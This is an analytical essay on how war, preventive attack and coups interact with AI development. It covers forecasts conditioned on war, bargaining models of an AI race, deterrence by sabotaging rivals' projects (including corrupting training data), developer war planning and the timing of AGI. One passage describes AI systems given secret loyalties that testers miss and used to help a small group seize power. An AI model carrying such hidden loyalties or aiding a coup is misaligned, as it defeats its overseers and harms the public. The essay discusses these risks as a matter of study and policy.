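Readers must also adjust these forecasts for events other than war that they leave out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought regulation was as likely as war to derail AI by 2043. In the short term, a deliberate slowdown may matter more than war, since Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A developer who plans around one of these forecasters' dates should therefore treat it as close to the earliest plausible date given that forecaster's view of the technology, and allow more time for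 a pause than for a war.

### Expert panels and forecasts of war after AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had separate questions on nuclear catastrophe and AI catastrophe. Participants did not have to assume peace when forecasting AI catastrophe, so any allowance they made for war is an unstated part of their forecasts. Someone who expected a nuclear war in 2040 might have given a lower chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 for that reason, but readers could not tell this from the forecast alone.

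The institute has also used conditional trees, in which forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome if an earlier event happens and if it does not. This method could separate war from the rest of a forecast. If forecasters gave AGI by 2035 a 60% chance without a major war and 30% with one, and thought such a war 15% likely, the unconditional chance would be 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 30%, or 55.5%. But a tree allows for war explicitly only if its builders add a branch for it.

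Other forecasts estimate the chance of war after AGI. In a November 2024 copy of Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, the combined forecast from 36 forecasters was 10%, and the mean was 13.5%. By October 2025 the combined forecast was 8%. Spread evenly over five years, the two combined forecasts come to about 1.7–2.1% a year, compared with the 1.1% a year implied by the site's forecast of a world war before 2050.

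This may not mean that forecasters expect AGI to make war more likely. The phrase "will there have been" could cover a war that started before AGI. If it does, and AGI arrives eight years after the question opened, the 10% chance is spread over thirteen years, which is only about 0.8% a year. Few people had answered, and those who did may have had different kinds of AGI in mind.

*Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, a question in the same series by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024), stood at 30% in October 2025, with 34 forecasters. If this is consistent with the 8% forecast for a world war, most worlds in which deterrence fails must avoid a world war in those five years. Even if world wars happened only in worlds without deterrence, they would happen in only about a quarter of those worlds. One possible explanation is that forecasters expect a country with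 overwhelming AI to get its way without fighting, but we can't infer this from the numbers alone.

### Why a conditional probability does not show causation

Suppose forecasters agreed that a world war was more likely if AGI arrived by 2035 than if it did not. It would be tempting to conclude that AGI makes war more likely, but rivalry between America and China could produce the same pattern by making both AGI and war more likely. Imagine that strong and weak rivalry are equally probable, with these invented chances:

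| | AGI by 2035 | War in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry | 80% | 15% |
| Weak rivalry | 40% | 3% |

In this example, the chance of war at each level of rivalry is the same whether or not AGI has arrived, so delaying AGI would not prevent any wars. The overall chance of war is higher in worlds with AGI by 2035 (11%) than in worlds without it (6%) only because strong rivalry is more common in the worlds with AGI.

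The bias can also go the other way. AGI's arrival is evidence that no war derailed it first, so the worlds that reach AGI may be more peaceful than average. Even if AGI makes war more likely, it could then be followed by fewer wars than one would expect in a randomly chosen world.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders need only the chance of derailment in worlds on course for AGI, so their multiplication still works if rivalry causes both the progress towards AGI and the derailment. But someone deciding whether slower AI development would prevent a war needs to know how AGI itself affects the risk of war.

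Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the same problem with an election. Voters may choose the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy afterwards does not show that the opposition caused it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested approximating a causal forecast by adding more conditions. In the example above, that means comparing worlds with the same level of rivalry, which makes the apparent effect of AGI disappear. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters.

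It is not yet clear that AI forecasters are good enough for this. The best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, but AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Like human forecasters, they have also tended to underestimate AI progress. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes. Nobody can do that with a real war. A forecaster who left out an important common cause of AGI and war would also still get the wrong answer, however many other conditions they included.

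## Whether AI development itself makes war more likely

Premise 3, that safety work does not lower the chance of war, leaves open whether AI development raises it. Governments may fight over AI itself. A state that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead might attack while it still can, and progress in AI would then help cause the war that interrupts it.

### Why a peaceful bargain can fail

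Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. He finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate both. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a bargain but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and no authority above states can enforce it.

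Fearon explains preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, as a commitment problem. A rival's growth alone is not enough to cause such a war, because the rising state could make concessions to keep the peace. But it cannot credibly promise to continue them once it is strong.

Suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 100 units, which yields 10 units over the next few years and 90 after that. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, a war would destroy 20% of the value, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 50% × 80, or 40 units, to each country. An even split is worth 50, so both prefer peace.

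Now suppose B is about to develop AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 10%. A later war over the remaining 90 units would be worth only 7.2 units to A (10% of 72), so B would need to offer A barely more than that. Even if B gave A all 10 units in the meantime, A would end up with about 17, so it does better to attack now and get 40. B also gets only 40 from that war and would gladly promise A half of everything to avoid it, but once B had the AI, keeping the promise would mean giving A about 38 units more than it needed to.

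In general, A attacks if

*p*₁(1 − *d*)(*V*₁ + *V*₂) > *V*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *d*)*V*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, *d* is the share of value that war destroys, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the amounts at stake before and after.

Whether A goes to war depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift. If A's chance of winning fell only to 46% over the same few years, waiting would be worth up to 43 units, and A would keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of war in several models that had looked unrelated. It also describes a separate danger, the cost of staying armed. If keeping level with B cost A 15 of its 50 units, peace would be worth 35, and A might prefer a war that ended the threat, even with no shift in power.

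A more destructive war makes waiting more attractive.

| Share of value that war destroys | A attacks now | A waits, and B concedes all 10 units first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 14.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 11.8 |
| 90% | 5 | 10.9 |

A prefers to wait if war would destroy more than about 76% of the value. A full nuclear exchange would probably destroy more than that, but a limited attack that stayed limited would not.

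### Applying the theory to an AI race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They borrow two assumptions from people who want America to race to build it. One is that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should also expect China or Russia to consider attacking the American project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. They do not argue that either assumption is true.

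They see three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt them all. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no race to win. America might hide its progress, but a project that needs so many chips, researchers and so much electricity would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back from war because they expected to win the race, but then they would have to be close behind, and America would have no spare time for safety work.

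Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly attacked the leader. This is weak evidence, because players don't suffer the losses that a real war would cause.

Whether states can avoid the race depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer while the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how supporters of racing see the choice, using payoffs of 3 for each state if both hold back, 2 for each if both race, and 4 for a lone racer while the other gets nothing. A state should then race whatever the other does. Both sets of numbers are only illustrations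 of a disagreement over whether racing alone and winning is worth more than shared restraint. It is worth less if the lone racer is likely to lose control of its system or be attacked before finishing it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of a race: a rival could win it, it could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Their argument about war needs weaker premises than the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. It assumes only that governments compete hard and cannot tell how strong each other's AI is. No one can count AI capabilities the way officials count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A government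 that feared AI could find its missile submarines might also fire early in a crisis, even if the fear was groundless.

These routes depend mostly on private information and haste, so they could lead to war even if no state gained a decisive advantage. The commitment problem would add to the risk if technology sped up. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling of AI would probably bring a century's technological progress in a decade. In the example above, peace held when A's chance of winning fell by 4 points, but a fall ten times as large in the same time, from 50% to 10%, led to war.

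The theory is well developed, but its application to AI is conjecture. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project because it feared being overtaken. Iran struck Amazon's data centres, but for a different reason.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the fear of attack could prevent a race. They argue that any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project, and this expectation should deter it from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

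Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.
2. Spies can find out roughly how far a project has got.
3. Sabotage is fairly easy, and protecting a project against it is slow and expensive.
4. Governments would sooner attack than accept a large disadvantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of attacks that starts with spying and moves to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, followed by physical strikes and finally a wider war. The researchers think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which they estimate would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data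 centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

To stop sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to explain in advance which actions they would respond to and how, to put data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that inspectors can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

In the example, this would help because A would have a less destructive option than war. If a cyberattack destroyed only 2% of the value and kept A's chance of winning at 50%, each side could expect about 49 units from an even split. But B might treat the cyberattack as an act of war, and A might have to repeat it every year.

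*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is not credible, because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of them on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

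The objection about physical strikes seems right for two countries the size of America and China. Iran's drones did shut down Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but those sites were few and close to Iran. Hidden sabotage is more plausible. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant without starting a war, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the plant recovered. The objection that there is no obvious time to attack is harder to answer, because an attacker that acted early might hit a harmless commercial project, and one that waited for proof might act too late.

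MAIM also complicates premise 3. If a rival might attack because it fears a developer will lose control of its AI, alignment work that foreign governments could check would remove one reason for war. It would not remove the fear that the developer's government will use the AI against them. Better security might make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that mere rumours of heavily fortified data centres could alarm rivals, and Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who cannot steal an American project's results have more reason to attack it. So technical safety work could make war more or less likely, though nobody has shown that either effect is large.

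### Whether leaders would really attack

States have attacked the weapons programmes of weaker rivals, as Israel did when it bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But great powers have generally left one another's programmes alone, even when they were frightened. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but America attacked neither country.

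Germany in 1914 may be an exception. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of its general staff, wanted war sooner rather than later because Russia was rearming quickly, though historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Neither of the two cases after 1945 led to war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and a war during a shift in power is not necessarily preventive.

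Leaders would also have to believe that a decisive shift was coming. Suppose A thinks that B's AI may not change anything, in which case A would keep half of the later 90 units. A attacks only if it thinks the shift is at least 40% likely when war would destroy 20% of the value, or about 74% likely when war would destroy half.

Rendall and colleagues think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they add that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious burst of AI progress could change leaders' minds. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because so many advanced chips are made there.

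Recent policy suggests that neither the United States nor China is acting as if a decisive shift were near. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, but his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to try.

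A RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists variables that would make preventive war over AGI more or less likely. The study also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, it concludes that the race will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone trying to warn governments, because officials who take powerful AI more seriously may regulate it better but may also fear a rival's project more.

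Other security scholars doubt that the shift would be decisive. In Perry World House and RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, one of the two assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* is wrong, and the main danger is that leaders mistakenly believe in a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want America to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the race. In the example, A's chance of winning would fall less with such preparations.

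Preventive war over AI therefore seems possible but unlikely as long as leaders doubt that a decisive shift is coming and fear nuclear retaliation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of the probability of war only modestly to account for AI progress. A larger increase would require evidence that governments had begun to plan a preventive attack.

### Whether AI could help keep the peace

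AI might also make bargains easier to keep. States often resist inspections because inspectors could learn military or commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a data centre's code and commands and report only whether the site was obeying an agreement. If B could prove this way that it was not building a decisive weapon, A would have no reason to attack. Such inspectors are still speculative, and both governments would have to trust them.

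Rendall and colleagues list other possible benefits. Economic growth could leave states with less to fight over, and AI might judge the costs of war without the emotions and mental shortcuts that mislead people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

Better information would reduce the danger that both sides expect to win, but it would not solve a commitment problem. In Powell's example, British leaders in the late 1930s did not at first know how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became more certain that they could not satisfy him, and more willing to fight. If a government learned from an accurate AI forecast that it would be helpless in three years, war could become more likely.

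### Coups and civil conflict

Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, where power shifts quickly between groups that cannot credibly commit to sharing it. Katzke and Futerman apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that if superintelligence would let a state overpower other states, it would also let whoever controlled it at home, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, overpower the rest of the country. They conclude that a successful coup would become far more likely.

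In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how AI could help people seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and AI systems could replace many of them. The researchers worry most about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models.

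The Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the first step of this argument. A KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the plot soon collapsed. Machines trained to obey might have carried out the order. The rest of the argument is conjecture, since nobody has yet used AI to replace an army.

Such a coup would not necessarily start a civil war. If one group had overwhelming power, resistance might end within days. Civil war seems more likely if rival factions each controlled some powerful AI, or if one faction expected its rival to gain sole control and acted first, as A does in the example.

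Developers have more influence over the risk of civil war than over a foreign war. They can search their models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with a coup, and make sure no small group controls the strongest ones. This is technical safety work, and it could lower the chance of civil war, so premise 3 is weakest here.

Mass unemployment could also lead to civil conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the disruption caused by rapid automation as a threat to political stability. Some evidence suggests that labour-saving machines can cause unrest. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) studied the English riots of 1830, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines, and found that parishes with the machines were much more likely to have riots. The effect was weaker where workers could find other jobs.

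Evidence from civil war is more mixed. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that violence in Colombia rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, and in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose. They argue that lower wages make joining an armed group more attractive, while there is more to steal in richer oil regions. AI could have both effects if it reduced wages and concentrated wealth in a few companies.

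But Colombia already had rebels and paramilitaries for people to join. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and no civil war followed. Job losses from AI could well lead to riots and more extreme politics in a rich democracy, but there is little evidence that they would be enough to start a civil war.

### One developer's influence and the industry's

If AI progress raises the chance of war, developers as a group have some influence over that chance, but one company may have very little. Suppose, for illustration, that progress by all developers adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war over ten years. Suppose also that one company accounts for a fifth of that progress, and that its competitors would make up 90% of its share if it stopped. By stopping alone, the company would reduce the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points. If all developers slowed down, they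 might remove most of the 5 points.

The calculation assumes that each company's effect is proportional to its share of progress, which would be wrong for a company far ahead of the rest. If that company slowed down and the next company was in the same country and a year behind, the country's lead over its rival would shrink by about a year. If the next company was in the rival country, a long enough slowdown could put the rival ahead, and the government of the company that slowed down would become the frightened one.

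A company's statements also matter, because preventive war depends on what leaders believe. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. A rival could act on such a statement before the company builds the system.

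A company can be partly responsible for a war even if it could not have prevented it. Suppose ten factories discharge waste into a river, and the waste from any six would kill the fish. No factory could save the fish by stopping alone, but it would be strange to conclude that no factory was responsible for their deaths. Similarly, an executive who says "if we stop, others will continue" may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. That supports premise 4, which is about what one developer can change, but it does not show that the company bears no responsibility for the race or has no reason to seek an agreement with the others.

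## What a developer can still do, and whether to hurry or wait

Contrary to premise 4, a developer can do things that matter besides its technical safety work. It can prepare for a war, help governments avoid one, and have some influence on when advanced AI arrives. Some people think AI companies should hurry, so that the most dangerous step happens while the great powers are still at peace.

### Spreading and protecting sites

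A developer with several sites is less likely to lose everything to one attack, blackout or uprising. If each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a war, a developer with one site has a 10% chance of losing all its compute. With four equal sites and independent attacks, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least one site rises to 34%. Spreading out therefore improves the company's chance of survival, though the expected loss is still 10% of its compute. Spreading out helps less if one enemy attacks every site, as Iran did with Amazon's data centres in two countries.

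Developers already spread their work across several sites, partly because few places have enough electricity. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. This requires fast connections between sites and more buildings to guard, and chips sit idle until data arrives from other sites. Using several suppliers also helps, but only up to a point. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which all depend on TSMC to make them.

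Moving abroad can work if a company starts early. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let the government store data abroad, and the country's largest bank later moved its systems to a foreign cloud in under 45 days. A developer could copy its weights faster, but it might not find enough available chips abroad, and its government might forbid exporting the weights.

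Stronger buildings offer some protection against drones and gunfire. The concrete shelters Ukraine has built around large transformers can stop drones and debris, but not a direct hit from a heavy missile. AI campuses are harder to protect because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the equipment needed to remove that heat has to be outdoors. Heavy fortification might also alarm a rival.

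### Securing models when staff have to leave

Developers' existing emergency plans are mostly for harm that AI causes. Chinese guidelines for generative AI divide an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers' safety frameworks fit the first two phases, and compares this kind of preparation to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A developer cannot prevent a war, so its plan for one has to deal mostly with response and recovery.

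California also requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. These rules would achieve little if the office that receives the reports had closed.

A war plan would have to specify who can shut a model down and who holds the keys to its encrypted weights. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 pieced together many of the documents that staff had shredded. Destroying an encryption key is faster and more thorough than shredding, provided nobody has kept another copy. But it could also permanently destroy a model that hospitals rely on, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

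Dividing the key among several people is less drastic. If restoring it takes any three of five trustees, two rival factions cannot each have enough. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a backup key in a similar way, with parts held by seven people in different countries. In a war, however, trustees might be unable to travel, or soldiers might force them to cooperate. Dividing the key also does not protect a model while it is running, because the servers have already decrypted its weights.

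### Agreeing wartime terms in advance

A contract can settle in peacetime what a government may demand in a war. American airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise aircraft for emergencies in return for ordinary government business. In August 2021, the Pentagon used 18 of their airliners to move people evacuated from Afghanistan. The airlines knew their obligations beforehand, and the military did not have to seize any aircraft.

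SpaceX's experience in Ukraine shows what can happen without such terms. In 2022 the company supplied satellite internet to Ukraine with few agreed terms for its military use. Elon Musk, its chief executive, refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and argued publicly with the Pentagon about who should pay. The Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023.

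A developer could keep a model's weights and offer a government reliable access through the developer's servers, under a contract that names the court that would settle disputes. The developer might lose business to a less demanding competitor, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows that a government may punish a supplier that insists on limits. Contracts are weakest in a civil war, when each side may claim to be the customer and reject the named court.

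### Safety knowledge that survives the company

If a war destroys a developer or scatters its staff, others can continue its safety work only if they know how it was done. Developers have begun to share some of this knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software. A company that shares what it knows loses some of its advantage over competitors, and details of how safeguards fail can help attackers.

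Documents may also leave out what matters most. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Engineers eventually found that the material depended on an impurity that the original makers hadn't known was important. Training people at several institutions is slower than publishing a manual, but it preserves skills that nobody has thought to write down.

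### The US–China dialogue

Governments can try to prevent wars by warning each other about accidents and checking that promises are kept. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, so that Soviet leaders would not mistake the flight for an attack.

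In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

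When the channel was announced, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials still had to settle how it would work when Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed there that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports, and his administration had just tightened controls on chips for China.

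Channels like this tend to fail when relations are worst. American and Chinese officers have met under a maritime safety agreement since 1998, but China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024 (UA.News, *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). The two militaries are talking again and held a separate meeting on crisis communication in early November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an AI emergency.

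### Whether developers can help keep the peace

The best argument that developers can still make a difference is that governments lack the information they would need to warn each other. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in a Slovenian newspaper, points out that no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House's recent voluntary accord with AI companies does not require them to notify regulators either. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share responsibility, and many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Developers in either country could report incidents without waiting for a law, in enough detail for their government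 to warn the other.

Private experts have helped with verification before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American scientists to install seismometers near a Soviet nuclear test site. Their work showed that on-site monitoring of a test ban was practical, when the two governments had no such arrangement. Limits on AI will probably be harder to check. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord recalled that the superpowers' verification methods included sawing weapons in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Aerial photographs can't show that every copy of a model is gone, so inspectors would have to count chips and check what they were used for, which developers know more about than most officials do.

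However, nobody elected these companies to conduct diplomacy. American law forbids private citizens from negotiating without permission with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although prosecutors have almost never enforced it. Foreign officials might also doubt a promise that the company's own government could overrule.

Developers' incentives are also mixed. They sell to armed forces, and warnings about Chinese progress help them argue for public support and for restrictions on their competitors. Reporting an incident embarrasses the company. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, says American developers must keep their technological lead, so he may not welcome a company that offers to slow down.

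Statements about slowing down have often had little effect. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded the AI company xAI the same year. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a somewhat slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that competition with geopolitical adversaries made this difficult. By September prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation.

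A company can sincerely promise to slow down only if others do, because slowing down alone may achieve little. But competitors need a way to check each other's compliance, and an agreement among them to delay products might break competition law. They would probably need a government's permission, and a slowdown that included China would need an agreement between states. A developer therefore has much less chance of making peace itself than of making such agreements easier to reach, so its most useful contribution to peace is likely to be technical information and inspection methods.

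### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the distinction between state risks, which build up over time, and step risks, which come with a transition. Great-power war is mainly a state risk, so if an aligned superintelligence could prevent wars, launching it earlier would leave fewer years in which one might start. But hurrying leaves less time to make the launch safe, and a race to launch could itself provoke a war.

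The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* says Bostrom thought in 2014 that state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI, which favours delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches conclusions more favourable to speed, but he counts only the interests of people alive now. If they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

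(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, he often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also warns that AI close to AGI could raise the stakes between countries enough to cause a major war, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. The pause could be especially dangerous because rivals would know that a powerful system existed and might attack before its owner deployed it.

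In Bostrom's argument, the main reason to hurry is death from disease and ageing, not war. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from these causes, or roughly 0.75% of humanity a year. If a war that would kill a tenth of humanity had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the expected yearly death rate. Someone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait, because an AI catastrophe could prevent those generations from existing. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that Bostrom and Amodei have both recently argued for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

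### How much a year's delay costs

Suppose war has a 1% chance of starting each year and would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Waiting a year then adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk (1% × 10 percentage points). If a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than that, waiting is better.

The war itself would also do harm, which matters for this choice only if advanced AI would have prevented it. With both effects included,

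cost of a year's delay = *h* × [(*w* − *q*) + *e* × *k*]

where *h* is the yearly chance of war, *w* and *q* are the chances of an AI catastrophe with and without a war, *k* is the harm of the war as a percentage of the harm of an AI catastrophe, and *e* is the share of the war risk that advanced AI would remove.

| Assumptions | Cost of a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance of war, counting only AI risk | 0.1 |
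| The same, with a 0.4% chance of war | 0.04 |
| The same, with a 2% chance of war | 0.2 |
| 1% chance; war is 5% as bad as an AI catastrophe, and AI would end war | 0.15 |
| 1% chance; war is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and AI would end war | 0.6 |
| The same, but AI would not end war | 0.1 |

The last row is still based on the assumption that AI becomes safe from the effects of war once the transition is over. If a war in later years could raise the chance of an AI catastrophe just as much, the added risk from a year's delay would be zero.

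McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. That is ten times the 0.1 points that a year's wait adds in the table's first row, and more than it adds in any other row. Under the first row's assumptions about AI risk, hurrying would be better only if the yearly chance of war were above 10%. His guess is very uncertain, though, and safety work has diminishing returns. If each year's work removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk, starting from 10%, the yearly reduction would fall from 1 point to 0.1 after about 22 years. Waiting longer would then add more risk than it removed, if war would still raise AI risk by 10 points.

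A government worried about its own survival may launch AGI much sooner than is best for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the best time to launch at the point where the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the background chance of extinction. If safety work lowers AI risk by a tenth each year and other dangers have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing extinction, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at about 9%. Sharing a safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 5% could therefore lead that government to launch immediately, when humanity would do better to wait.

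The table also assumes that hurrying does not change the chance of war. Suppose a race would produce advanced AI in two years with a 2% chance of war each year, while a slower, agreed programme would take three years with a 1% chance each year. The chance of war before the AI arrives would be about 4% in the race and about 3% in the slower programme. Hurrying would then make war more likely and leave less time for safety work.

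One developer can seldom delay AI for the whole world by a year. If competitors again made up 90% of the lost progress, a company that paused for a year would delay AI by only about five weeks. The costs and benefits of delay would shrink by roughly the same proportion, so whether to wait would still depend on how much safety work researchers could do in that time.
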